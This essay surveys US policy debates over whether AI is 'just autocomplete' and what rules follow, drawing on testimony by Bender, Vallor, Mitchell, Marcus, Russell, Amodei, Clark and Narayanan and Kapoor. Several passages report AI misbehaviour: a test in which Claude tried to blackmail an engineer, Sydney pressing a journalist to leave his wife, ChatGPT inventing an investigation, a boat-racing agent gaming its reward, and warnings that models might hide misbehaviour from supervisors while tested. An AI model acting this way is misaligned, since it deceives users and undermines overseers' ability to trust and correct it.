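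People may defer to machine output even when they know a machine produced it. Mitchell told a Senate subcommittee about "automation bias" in journalism (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). A reporter working from generated text may accept it because it came from an automated system, even where it differs from what the reporter would have written.

Bender proposes a legal duty to disclose when text, images or decisions come from a machine. That would help people who would otherwise be deceived, but it may not do much about the reflex to attribute understanding to machines, which Weizenbaum's secretary showed even though she knew she was typing to a program.

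### Moving the blame

When an official says that the computer made a decision, no person appears to be responsible for it. Bender told the House that programs "are not the kind of thing that can take responsibility". She wanted it always to be clear which person or organisation was accountable for harm caused by an automated system.

Bender's 2026 article draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 account of why it is hard to hold anyone responsible for what computer systems do. Many people build, buy and operate a system, so no single person seems to have caused what it does. Software licences deny liability, and customers accept bugs as normal. The computer itself is also easy to blame when something goes wrong. Bender thinks humanlike descriptions make these problems worse, because they suggest that the system could exercise judgement and perhaps even be held responsible.

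Sometimes a person with very little power gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. For example, the safety driver in a self-driving car test may take the blame for a failure, which protects the company that designed the system.

Talk of intelligent machines can also hide workers. Bender quotes the line "AI is always people" from *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna. She gives the example of Amazon's "just walk out" shops, whose automatic payment system relied on workers in India. Data workers also rate the answers that companies use to refine chatbots.

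This argument for regulating companies depends less on the autocomplete claim than any other. A delivery firm is generally liable if its driver injures someone on the job, even though the driver understands the road. Companies have no minds, yet they can be sued. Proof that a model understood its instructions would not excuse its maker unless a legislature made the model a legal person that could be sued in the maker's place.

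Saying that humans are responsible rules out blaming the machine, but deciding which humans are responsible is harder. A developer trains a model, another business builds a product on it, and a customer uses that product in a way neither expected. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had served on OpenAI's board, told the senators that it was very unclear how these parties should share responsibility. She added that ordinary software was not a promising precedent, because many experts thought liability law had worked badly there.

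### Who gains from talk of powerful minds

In August 2023 Bender and Hanna, director of research at Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, made their case to a wider audience in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They cited wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages as harms from AI. Hundreds of industry leaders had signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war and pandemics. Executives had made voluntary promises to President Biden, which Bender and Hanna called "toothless". They accused the companies of using frightening language to direct regulators towards imaginary dangers.

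They also attacked the research behind the warnings. Microsoft had claimed in a 155-page paper to have found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. OpenAI had reported that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. Nobody outside the company could check this because OpenAI would not describe the data, which is a good reason to make companies disclose more.

Their suspicion that the claim was hype now looks less justified. According to Hendrix, William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI over safety, told senators in September 2024 that a new OpenAI system had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal. The organisers of such competitions set new problems every year.

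In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna extend the charge to the whole industry and treat people who promise a machine utopia and people who fear extinction as believers in the same fantasy. They trace hype back to the field's beginning. Their *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* describes how John McCarthy needed a name for a 1956 workshop covering diverse research communities. According to Bender's 2026 article, "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term even then, meant to appeal to a funding agency.

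The 2026 article cites estimates that worldwide investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, and that AI companies received 64% of the funding for American startups in the first half of 2025. Bender told National Geographic that when companies say "AI", they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", a remark repeated in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). She applied the same reasoning to the companies' warnings, which she told the BBC were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

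Company forecasts can also end up in official policy. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in a speech on the EU budget that AI was expected to approach human reasoning the following year, not around 2050 as officials had once thought. In November a group of scientists published an open letter asking her to withdraw the claim because the Commission had relied on statements by the heads of AI companies, which the scientists regarded as marketing. Their objection would hold even if the forecast came true, since a government that plans its budget around a prediction should have better evidence for it than claims by companies selling the technology.

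A claim can still be true when the person making it has something to sell. Toner told the Senate hearing that people outside the industry often treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while many people inside the leading companies seriously expect to build it. Some of them thought it could be one to three years away. Neither Toner nor Saunders was selling anything, and both wanted binding rules.

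The charge of self-interest is more convincing when it concerns what companies do. Vallor (2023) pointed out in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor* that several companies had cut their ethics and safety staff in 2022 and 2023. Some of them then sought public and philanthropic money to study the dangers of future models, and many of the same industry leaders warned that regulation would delay that work. She summarized their message as a promise to protect everyone as long as governments did not intervene.

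### What legislators heard

On 28 September 2023 Representative Bobby Scott, a Virginia Democrat, held a roundtable on AI and work. The House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats published his opening remarks in *Ranking Member Scott Hosted a Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2023). Scott described AI as a machine's ability to perform "the cognitive functions we associate with human minds" and warned of lost jobs and privacy and obstacles to union organising. Bender also gave opening remarks at the event, which the University of Washington's *Videos, Slides, Posters and Blogs* lists as "AI in the Workplace: New Crisis or Longstanding Challenge".

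Three weeks later, in her testimony to the House subcommittees, Bender rejected the kind of definition Scott had used. She advised legislators to say "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence" because it leads to better questions, such as what a company is automating and why, who benefits, who gets hurt, and which existing regulations apply. She asked for disclosure of automation and training data, clear accountability, and a way for people to seek redress. She also wanted national funding for humanities and social science research on how technology affects society. Scott had raised many of the same concerns, but from a definition that Bender considers confused.

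Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 8 November 2023. She is known for comparing AI to a mirror that reflects human data, but she did not use the comparison in her written testimony and mentioned her then-forthcoming book, *The AI Mirror*, only in a footnote.

Vallor's main concern was self-government. She objected to industry leaders who reduce a human being to something that completes economically valuable tasks and then present AI as superhuman. If citizens believe that machines will soon be wiser than they are, they have less reason to insist on making political decisions themselves. She called this a slow devaluation of people's capacity to govern themselves and thought it a greater danger than a violent uprising by machines.

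Vallor blamed the companies less than Bender and Hanna did. She said that if a dog chases a child on a bicycle, she blames the owner who didn't leash it. Companies follow the incentives the law gives them, and in her view democratic institutions had failed to provide good ones.

Vallor also rejected Yann LeCun's argument, which many opponents of regulation rely on, that today's tools pose no grave threat because they are unlikely to lead to general intelligence. She thought the danger came from weakened democracies that had not brought a new source of power under control. She considered many claims about human extinction "wildly exaggerated" but chose not to argue the point. She reasoned that if AI really were that dangerous, the worst response would be to believe that nobody could govern it.

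She offered steamboats as a precedent. In the 19th century their boilers exploded in ways that even experts often could not predict or explain. The federal government began regulating them in 1838 anyway, and revised the rules over several decades until they worked. The example is a good reply to people who say lawmakers must understand a technology before they regulate it. It is less useful against Martin Casado's demand for evidence of a new kind of risk, because the danger of steamboats was already obvious.

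Vallor recommended three rules. The first would require developers to assess how a system might affect people's basic rights before anyone uses it. She considered this most urgent in government and cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated system contributed to the suffering of thousands of innocent families and the government resigned in 2021. The second would require independent auditors to check high-risk systems throughout their use. The third would give victims of avoidable harm affordable ways to challenge decisions and obtain compensation.

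Mitchell made the closest connection between how models learn and what the law should require. She is a computer scientist who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, and she testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) recalled showing a system photographs of an oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was, because its training data leaned towards cheerful remarks. She compared machine learning to pressing dough into a mould.

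If data shapes a model, people who study the data should be able to predict what the model will do. Mitchell proposed controlled experiments in which researchers change the data, observe how the model's behaviour changes, and repeat the tests on larger versions of the model. She told Senator Alex Padilla that developers were like cooks who had no recipes and had never learned what each ingredient does to the cake.

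Mitchell thought the solutions to present harm and existential risk were "largely the same", and that this work would help with both. A model might activate weapons while lying about it, but she thought this was most likely if its training data contained something similar. She conceded that researchers disagree about whether models can produce things unlike anything in their data.

That disagreement matters to her proposal because reinforcement learning can reward strategies that appear in no document. Saunders told the same hearing that future systems might find new ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until release. An inspector who read only the training data could miss that. Mitchell's other proposals don't have this weakness, since they involve examining the finished system. She wanted companies to show evidence that their products treat different groups fairly and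 to open their development records to auditors. She also wanted stronger protections for whistleblowers.

People have since begun to argue for regulating companies without claiming that AI is just autocomplete. At a House hearing on AI at work in February 2026, Representative Mark DeSaulnier, a California Democrat, quoted a passage from *The AI Con* about companies accumulating wealth "by extracting value from other people's creative work, personal data, or labor". He did not discuss whether models understand anything. According to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *HELP Ranking Member DeSaulnier Remarks on Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, he called for worker representation and safeguards against abuse by employers, and said that some uses of AI showed promise.

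### A chatbot's words in court

A similar question has come up in a lawsuit that Megan Garcia filed against Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself after spending months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, the company's service for conversations with invented characters. The company argued that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, barred her claims.

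In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", because the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" should count as speech. (LLM stands for large language model.)

Conway left open for later in the case whether chatbots have free-speech protection, although some accounts make her order sound like a ruling that they have none. She made no finding about what the model understood, and she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She let Garcia's product-liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026 Garcia, Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to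 settle, so the court never decided whether the output was speech.

The autocomplete claim could help someone in Garcia's position, because a free-speech defence looks weaker if nobody meant anything by the words. But a listener's right to receive speech does not obviously depend on what happens inside the speaker, and a company can argue that it expressed itself by designing the chatbot. The complaint about missing age checks avoids this problem, because it would be just as strong if the chatbot understood every word.

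### If the models did understand

Most of the rules that these writers and witnesses proposed have at least one justification that would survive proof of understanding.

| Proposed rule | Justification that assumes no understanding | Justification that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose when text or a decision comes from a machine | No mind is behind the words | People defer to fluent text and may prefer to deal with a human |
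| Disclose training data | A model reproduces what it was trained on | The data may be private, biased or taken without consent |
| Make companies answer for outputs | A program cannot bear responsibility | The company profits from the product and can make it safer |
| Let people challenge automated decisions | Software has no judgement | Capable decision-makers also make mistakes |
| Require independent audits | Sellers pass off imitation as ability | Buyers cannot check a seller's promises for themselves |
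| Leave political decisions to elected officials | Computers lack wisdom | Voters did not elect the computer |
| Protect data workers | None | Workers deserve fair pay and safe conditions whatever they are building |

The 2024 Senate hearing provides some practical support for this case. Toner and Saunders both took seriously the possibility that companies would soon build AI as capable as people, and both asked for whistleblower protection. Toner also asked for transparency, independent audits and clearer liability, while Saunders asked for independent testing and a new oversight body. Mitchell, who compares learning to dough in a mould, had asked for much the same.

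Understanding would change how some of the rules should work. If a model can go well beyond its training data, disclosing that data reveals less about what the model will do, and auditors have to put more effort into testing the model itself. Liability also becomes harder to establish, because negligence generally depends on what a careful company could have foreseen, and a company may not foresee a plan that its model worked out alone. A legislature could respond by making developers pay for certain kinds of damage even when they were careful.

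Bender's advice about what to ignore depends much more on the autocomplete claim. She told the House that talk of autonomous thinking machines was "a deflection and a distraction", partly because it places the danger in the technology rather than in human choices. If models could understand and pursue goals, human choices would still matter, but legislators would also have to consider what a system might do without anyone having chosen it. Compensation would be a poor remedy for the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for a disaster that killed a large share of its customers.

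## The case for rules on models: imitation can itself be dangerous

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told senators in writing that current models "operate similarly to auto-complete functions on modern smartphones", though on a much larger and more complex scale. beSpacific's *Oversight of A.I.* quotes the passage. At the hearing Altman also asked Congress to consider licences for the most powerful models.

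Other witnesses who wanted strict rules on models accepted that developers train them to imitate text. Some argued that an imitator without understanding makes mistakes nobody can foresee, so someone should test powerful systems before their release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that people write because they want things, so a system that imitates their writing well may acquire their goals or act as if it had. Showing that a chatbot has a goal is much harder than documenting its mistakes, which anyone can do from outside.

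### Powerful and unreliable

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who has founded AI companies, appeared beside Altman before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He compared current systems to "bulls in a china shop: powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

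He described two failures that can occur without a chatbot having goals. One chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another had advised a user posing as a 13-year-old on how to deceive her parents so that she could go away with a 31-year-old man.

Marcus explained why he expected more of them when Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked about harmful content. Developers collect and label examples of harmful material, and the system then checks whether a new case resembles them. He said nobody can yet make a machine grasp harm "in the full breadth of its meaning". A request may therefore get through if it is dangerous in a way nobody has labelled. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers that June, Marcus (2023) asked the government to fund research on AI that could work out what people value, unlike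 systems "simply regurgitating statistics with little comprehension". He also called for licensing and for audits after release.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, demanded specific rules in plain English. Marcus first proposed a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines. A company releasing a system to 100 million people would have to make a case that its benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would check that case. Small research releases would need little more than registration. He also wanted an agency that could recall products, and funding for research into more trustworthy designs.

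Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a compute threshold would be the easiest test for requiring a licence, but that he would prefer one based on what a model can do, such as changing a person's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. A weak chatbot with a huge audience would therefore need Marcus's review but might not need Altman's licence, while a very capable model with few users might need only the licence.

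Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both men. She called AI "just a tool" and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of it. Hirono pointed out that the same system can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so it would be hard to separate the two with a rule about uses. Andrew Ng's comparison of models to motors has the same problem.

Marcus's concern can also apply to more capable models, which may make fewer errors and still do more damage because people trust them with more. The obvious objection is that if the danger is unreliability, better models should need less supervision, and a system that makes things up would be little help to a terrorist. Marcus himself described the technology's reasoning as limited and suggested that artificial general intelligence might be 50 years away, an estimate that now looks much too long. But he was also worried about what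 people were connecting these systems to. He was frightened by Auto-GPT, a program that let a model use the internet and write source code. A model with that kind of access can do more than mislead a reader, because a mistaken command can delete files or send money. Incidents involving agents in 2026 have made that worry less hypothetical.

Marcus told the senators that he had turned from technical writing to policy because of one episode. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, urged the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Marcus had expected the chatbot to make things up, but he was alarmed that Microsoft kept it on the market. Two months later Russell used the same conversation to argue that chatbots may be acquiring goals.

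### How an imitator might acquire goals

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, set out the argument in written testimony to the same subcommittee, which heard him on 25 July. It has four steps:

1. Training a language model is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy the behaviour of another intelligent system. Here the behaviour is human writing and speech.
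2. Every word a person writes is a decision, and goals guide those decisions. The writer may want to win an election, sell something or persuade someone to marry them.
3. A model trained on such writing may learn a "mode" for each goal. Models trained on a mixture of languages learn to keep the languages apart in a similar way.
4. Once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model will tend to choose words that help achieve the corresponding goal.

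The third step is the least certain, but there is a plausible reason for it. Keeping track of what the seller wants and which of the customer's doubts remain helps a model predict the next paragraph of a sales letter. Training rewards better predictions, so it could favour a model that represents the seller's aim. But representing an aim is different from having one, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone.

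Russell did not expect a model to have a single purpose, since it learns from millions of writers. It might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax. He thought it might be acceptable for a model to pursue a goal on a person's behalf, but that almost any personal goal would be a problem if a machine pursued it for itself.

He therefore made the whole argument in his testimony, but as a hypothesis. He wrote that models "may be forming their own objectives" and that nobody could find out what those objectives were. He went further when he spoke, telling the senators that models "probably absorb all-too-human goals", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation* (2024).

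Russell's main evidence was the behavior of the chatbot Sydney. When Roose tried to change the subject to garden rakes and programming languages, the chatbot kept returning to its declarations of love. It seemed to Russell to be pursuing a "marry me" goal. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts, after which the software erased the chatbot's memory and started again.

Critics of such readings say that people see human goals in text because humans normally write it. A simpler explanation for Sydney's persistence is that the conversation by then contained pages of romantic obsession, and the most likely continuation was more of the same. Microsoft's remedy of shortening conversations would help under either explanation, so it doesn't show which is right.

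Another of Russell's examples strengthens the objection. A medical researcher asked ChatGPT about a reference it had supplied, and ChatGPT eventually replied that "upon further investigation" the article might not exist. It had no internet access at the time and could not have investigated anything. If a model can describe an investigation that never took place, its declarations of love are weak evidence of a desire.

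The best reply is that the label matters less than the behaviour. A chatbot that reliably chooses words that persuade people will persuade them, whether or not it has a goal in any deeper sense. Researchers can also test whether a system is doing more than repeating itself by putting obstacles in its way. If it finds a new way to reach the same result each time one is blocked, calling it goal-directed helps to predict what it will do next. Sydney's transcript shows repetition and little of that flexibility.

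### Goals without a world model

Russell accepted much of the autocomplete claim. He wrote that ChatGPT might not be "answering questions in the usual sense", because it might not be consulting a coherent world model, or internal picture of how things are. He cited ChatGPT's invented facts and contradictory answers to simple questions, but called this evidence anecdotal. He added that a page torn from a book displays intelligent words without being intelligent. He thought language models did more than that, but nobody knew how much more.

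This fits awkwardly with his warning about goals. To pursue a goal effectively, a system needs some understanding of its situation, and one that contradicts itself will have trouble carrying out a long plan. Persuasion requires less, since it can work without accurate beliefs. Russell's examples of harm from acquired goals were accordingly about influence. He wrote that with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots every day, the effect on public opinion could be large and unpredictable. For example, hostility towards China might gradually grow and make nuclear war more likely.

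He also warned against relying on the weaknesses he listed. Models of the time could not deliberate beyond a fixed amount of calculation, which he thought made complex plans difficult, and they failed at adding long numbers. But many groups were already trying to get around such limits. He recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard read the remark the next morning and then worked out the nuclear chain reaction. Reasoning systems have since removed much of the limit on deliberation.

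Later training can also give models goals more directly. Russell distinguished imitation from the King Midas problem, in which a machine pursues an objective that people specified badly. He thought social media algorithms were an example, because companies trained them to maximise clicks and they did so by manipulating users. Reinforcement learning gives language models an objective of this kind, because it rewards finished tasks and correct answers. Someone who doubts that models acquire goals through imitation could still worry about what they learn from those rewards.

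### What the July witnesses wanted

Russell testified with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. All three wanted binding rules on models, but only Russell argued that the danger came from imitation.

| Witness | Danger he stressed | Main rules he proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Machines with objectives nobody chose or can inspect | A national agency; licences; a right to know when one is dealing with a machine; a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill; shutdown of systems that copy themselves or break into computers; recall of products that break the rules |
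| Bengio | Misuse, and systems whose strategies conflict with human values | Licences with duties to assess and reduce harm; independent audits; limits on publishing large models |
| Amodei | Help with biological weapons | Tests by outside and government experts before release; tighter control of the chip supply chain; public money for the science of testing |

Russell anticipated that developers might use the autocomplete claim as an excuse, arguing that they can't prevent bad behaviour "because LLMs have no notion of truth and are just trying to help". He rejected this argument. Makers of aircraft and medicines have to show that their products are safe before selling them, and he thought a developer that can't do the same should not sell its model. He wanted companies to recall systems that did anything from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company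 that risked losing its product would have a strong reason to find out how it worked.

Strict enforcement of that rule might have taken every chatbot off the market, because all of them at the time sometimes made false statements about real people. Russell seems to have accepted this, saying "so be it" if providers could not meet the safety criteria.

Bengio asked senators to consider who has access to an AI system, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how far its actions can reach. When Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked about paying people for their data, Bengio said that it was often impossible to trace an output to its source because these systems "are not just copying". He estimated that the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but gave no calculation to support the figure. He also proposed defensive research to address the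 remaining risk, carried out in non-profit laboratories in several countries so that the work would survive if one of their governments stopped being democratic.

Amodei's case had the most specific evidence and didn't depend on a theory about goals. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to see whether AI could help people misuse biology. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that models could already supply parts of it, "albeit incompletely and unreliably". He expected that they might fill all the gaps within two or three years.

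Ng had likened such help to advice on winning an Olympic medal, but Amodei was saying that expert knowledge was one of the main barriers and that models were beginning to lower it. If he was right about where that knowledge is missing, the models were also doing more than reciting a textbook. But his warning would be just as serious if they had pieced the steps together from obscure papers, because the danger came from the person who used the answer.

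Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, tended to combine these concerns. After the witnesses had discussed people using AI to make weapons, he described an AI that might develop a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply "on its own". Amodei had separated the two, and expected truly autonomous systems to come later than AI help with biology. He thought programs like Auto-GPT were not yet very effective but "a taste of the future".

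Hawley was more interested in who would control the technology. He got Amodei to confirm that reports of Google investing $300 million in Anthropic for at least 10% of the company sounded broadly correct. He also read out a report that workers in Kenya who screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average. Neither he nor the witnesses saw a need to choose between these problems and the risk of catastrophe. All three witnesses supported a duty to report serious AI incidents, which would help with both.

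### "A real and mysterious creature"

Altman told the Senate that people should think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, later said nearly the opposite, at first outside Congress.

In June 2025 Clark testified at a House hearing about competition with China. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes the session from the video. Clark said that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027. He asked for tighter chip export controls and stronger federal capacity to test models. He said safety would help American companies, as airbags and seat belts had helped sell cars.

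Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test scenario in which Anthropic's model, Claude, had tried to blackmail an engineer. Clark pointed to the value of testing and publishing such results, and Dunn replied that he was "not sure I feel a lot better". Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, observed that programmers no longer write each rule such a system follows and that the system in effect writes its own. Senator Ted Cruz, also a Texas Republican, had described AI differently, as "computer code developed by humans".

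In another exchange, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, asked whether Claude, given a year of someone's diary, could guess what the writer had left out. Clark said it sometimes could, and that American intelligence agencies should learn to use such abilities. Guessing what a diary omits is filling in missing text, as autocomplete does, and it could expose a person's secrets.

In his October 2025 essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", Clark described a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and accused some people of spending heavily to persuade the public otherwise. He asked readers to press companies to publish what they know about AI's effects on jobs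 and mental health, and about systems that do not behave as intended.

One of his main examples did not involve imitating text. In 2016 he and Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote about a program trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing game. It learned to circle and hit the same targets, repeatedly catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. This is a small example of Russell's Midas problem, and it shows that a simple program can pursue the wrong objective very persistently. The word "creature" suggests more than the example supports, since it doesn't show that a language model has a mysterious inner life.

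David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry turns the rules meant to control it to its own advantage. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

The concern was reasonable, and supporters of regulation had raised it first. At the May 2023 hearing, Marcus warned that regulation might amount to greenwashing, with requirements so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Altman warned of a similar danger, although his own company stood to gain from it. Hawley thought agencies usually end up serving the industries they supervise, so he wanted to let people sue AI companies directly. Marcus didn't want to rule out lawsuits but said they could take a decade or more.

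Anthropic answered Sacks's charge by saying that it had supported SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable models. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it a poor means of burdening start-ups. Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive, since a firm that already tests its models may gain when the law makes rivals do the same.

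Commercial interest can't explain everyone who holds these views, either. Russell and Bengio were academics, and both asked for rules that would have hurt AI companies, including Anthropic. Mowshowitz complained that Clark had been too reassuring in June and had held back what Anthropic knew about the dangers. A company's interest is a good reason to want independent evidence for its claims about its models, and outside audits would provide some.

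### Which claims need evidence from inside a model

Marcus's argument doesn't depend on how models work internally, because a record of false accusations and dangerous advice is enough to justify a review before release. Amodei's warning about biology mainly requires experiments that compare what people can do with and without a model's help. Both arguments would still hold if models were proven to understand nothing, but they would be weaker if careful tests found little harm.

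Russell's claim about acquired goals does depend on what happens inside the model. A transcript can't show whether a model is pursuing an aim or continuing a familiar kind of story, and neither can the blackmail test that worried Dunn. Interpretability researchers have since found signs that models plan some of their output in advance. That makes Russell's hypothesis more plausible, but planning the end of a sentence is very different from having a goal that persists across many conversations.

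Most of the rules Russell proposed could be applied without settling whether models have goals. If a system copies itself to another computer, a regulator could order its shutdown on that evidence alone, whether or not the system wanted to copy itself. Rules for models that have not yet misbehaved are harder to settle. If a model might have goals and hide them, passing a test is weaker evidence that it is safe, and the case for restricting it before anything goes wrong is stronger. If models have no goals to hide, testers could still miss a fault, but they would not have to worry that a model is behaving well because it is being watched.

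## Views that do not depend on how models work inside

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to keep becoming more capable, but they oppose the kind of licences for powerful models that Gary Marcus and Stuart Russell asked Congress for. Shreya Chowdhary, Justine Zhang and Ben Green, researchers at the University of Michigan, want people to resist the AI industry's promises whether or not those promises are accurate. Neither position depends on the claim that AI is just autocomplete, although both are easy to mistake for it because they reject much of what AI companies say.

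Denying that a model can do something is different from doubting how much will change if it can. When GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, one critic might have said that a text predictor can't reason about law. Another might have accepted the score but argued that exams test little of what lawyers do, and that law firms change slowly. Proof that GPT-4 could reason about law would have refuted the first critic, but not the second critic's point about law firms. Morris (2026) draws a similar distinction between "AI Denial" and "AI Normalcy" in *VET*, a framework for sorting public statements about AI.

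### Methods, applications and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published in April by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. The paper calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which does not mean its effects will be minor, and it expects them to arrive probably over decades.

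"AI as Normal Technology" separates three things that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Methods are techniques such as large language models. Applications are the products that companies build with those techniques. Adoption happens when people and firms start using the products, and it may require new jobs, routines and laws. A sudden advance in methods does not speed up applications and adoption by the same amount.

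Their main historical example is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness themselves.

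Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after OpenAI released them. OpenAI then launched GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. The increase supports their claim that products matter as much as methods, but it also shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption quickly.

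Many readers embraced the essay after GPT-5 disappointed them. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because they had never predicted that capabilities would stop improving. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, and that their view applies to all kinds of AI, not just language models.

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing work. But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

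"AI as Normal Technology" makes a few predictions about capability, including that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. It argues that such outcomes are partly random and that skilled people are already near the limit, an argument that doesn't depend on next-token prediction. Chatbots have since out-argued people in controlled debates, though people lose very little by changing their minds in a debate.

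### Control at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable AI systems from gaining dangerous power than try to give powerful systems the right goals, which is the approach many people who fear a loss of control take. They want businesses to audit and monitor AI systems, give each one only the access it needs, make its actions reversible where possible, and install automatic cut-offs. They expect this kind of supervision to make up a growing share of human work.

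Misuse is their best example of why AI cannot be controlled mainly from inside the model. Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for a persuasive email to a company's employee. The same email could be ordinary marketing, and only the criminal knows that other software has collected the employee's personal details and will use any stolen password. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the attack whoever wrote the email.

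Andrew Ng also preferred to regulate uses, but this argument is stronger than his comparison with motors because even a model that understood every word would still lack information about the user's plans. The argument is weaker when a request is plainly dangerous, such as one for detailed help in making a pathogen spread more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a model to refuse can deter casual attackers, but they expect determined ones to get around it.

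They therefore favour resilience (preparing society to limit damage and recover from it) over what they call nonproliferation (restricting who can obtain powerful AI).

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor's view | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties, incident reports and whistleblower protection | In favour | They help whatever AI turns into |
| Early-warning systems and stronger defences against known threats | In favour | They work against human attackers too |
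| Open models, more competition and several regulators | Cautiously in favour | They spread defences widely, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control |
| Licences to build or distribute powerful models | Against | Criminals can ignore them, and a few firms would gain more power |
| Bans on publishing model weights | Against | They keep useful tools from defenders and researchers |

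They argue that restrictions also create single points of failure. If thousands of products run on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s.

They also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say this concern, not profit, motivated many of the scholars who opposed California's SB 1047.

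Narayanan and Kapoor still list mass surveillance, discrimination, growing inequality, heavy job losses in some occupations and the decline of the free press as serious risks, and they blame people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna share many of these worries, but Narayanan and Kapoor hold them while assuming that AI will become far more advanced than it is now.

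### What one capable agent could do

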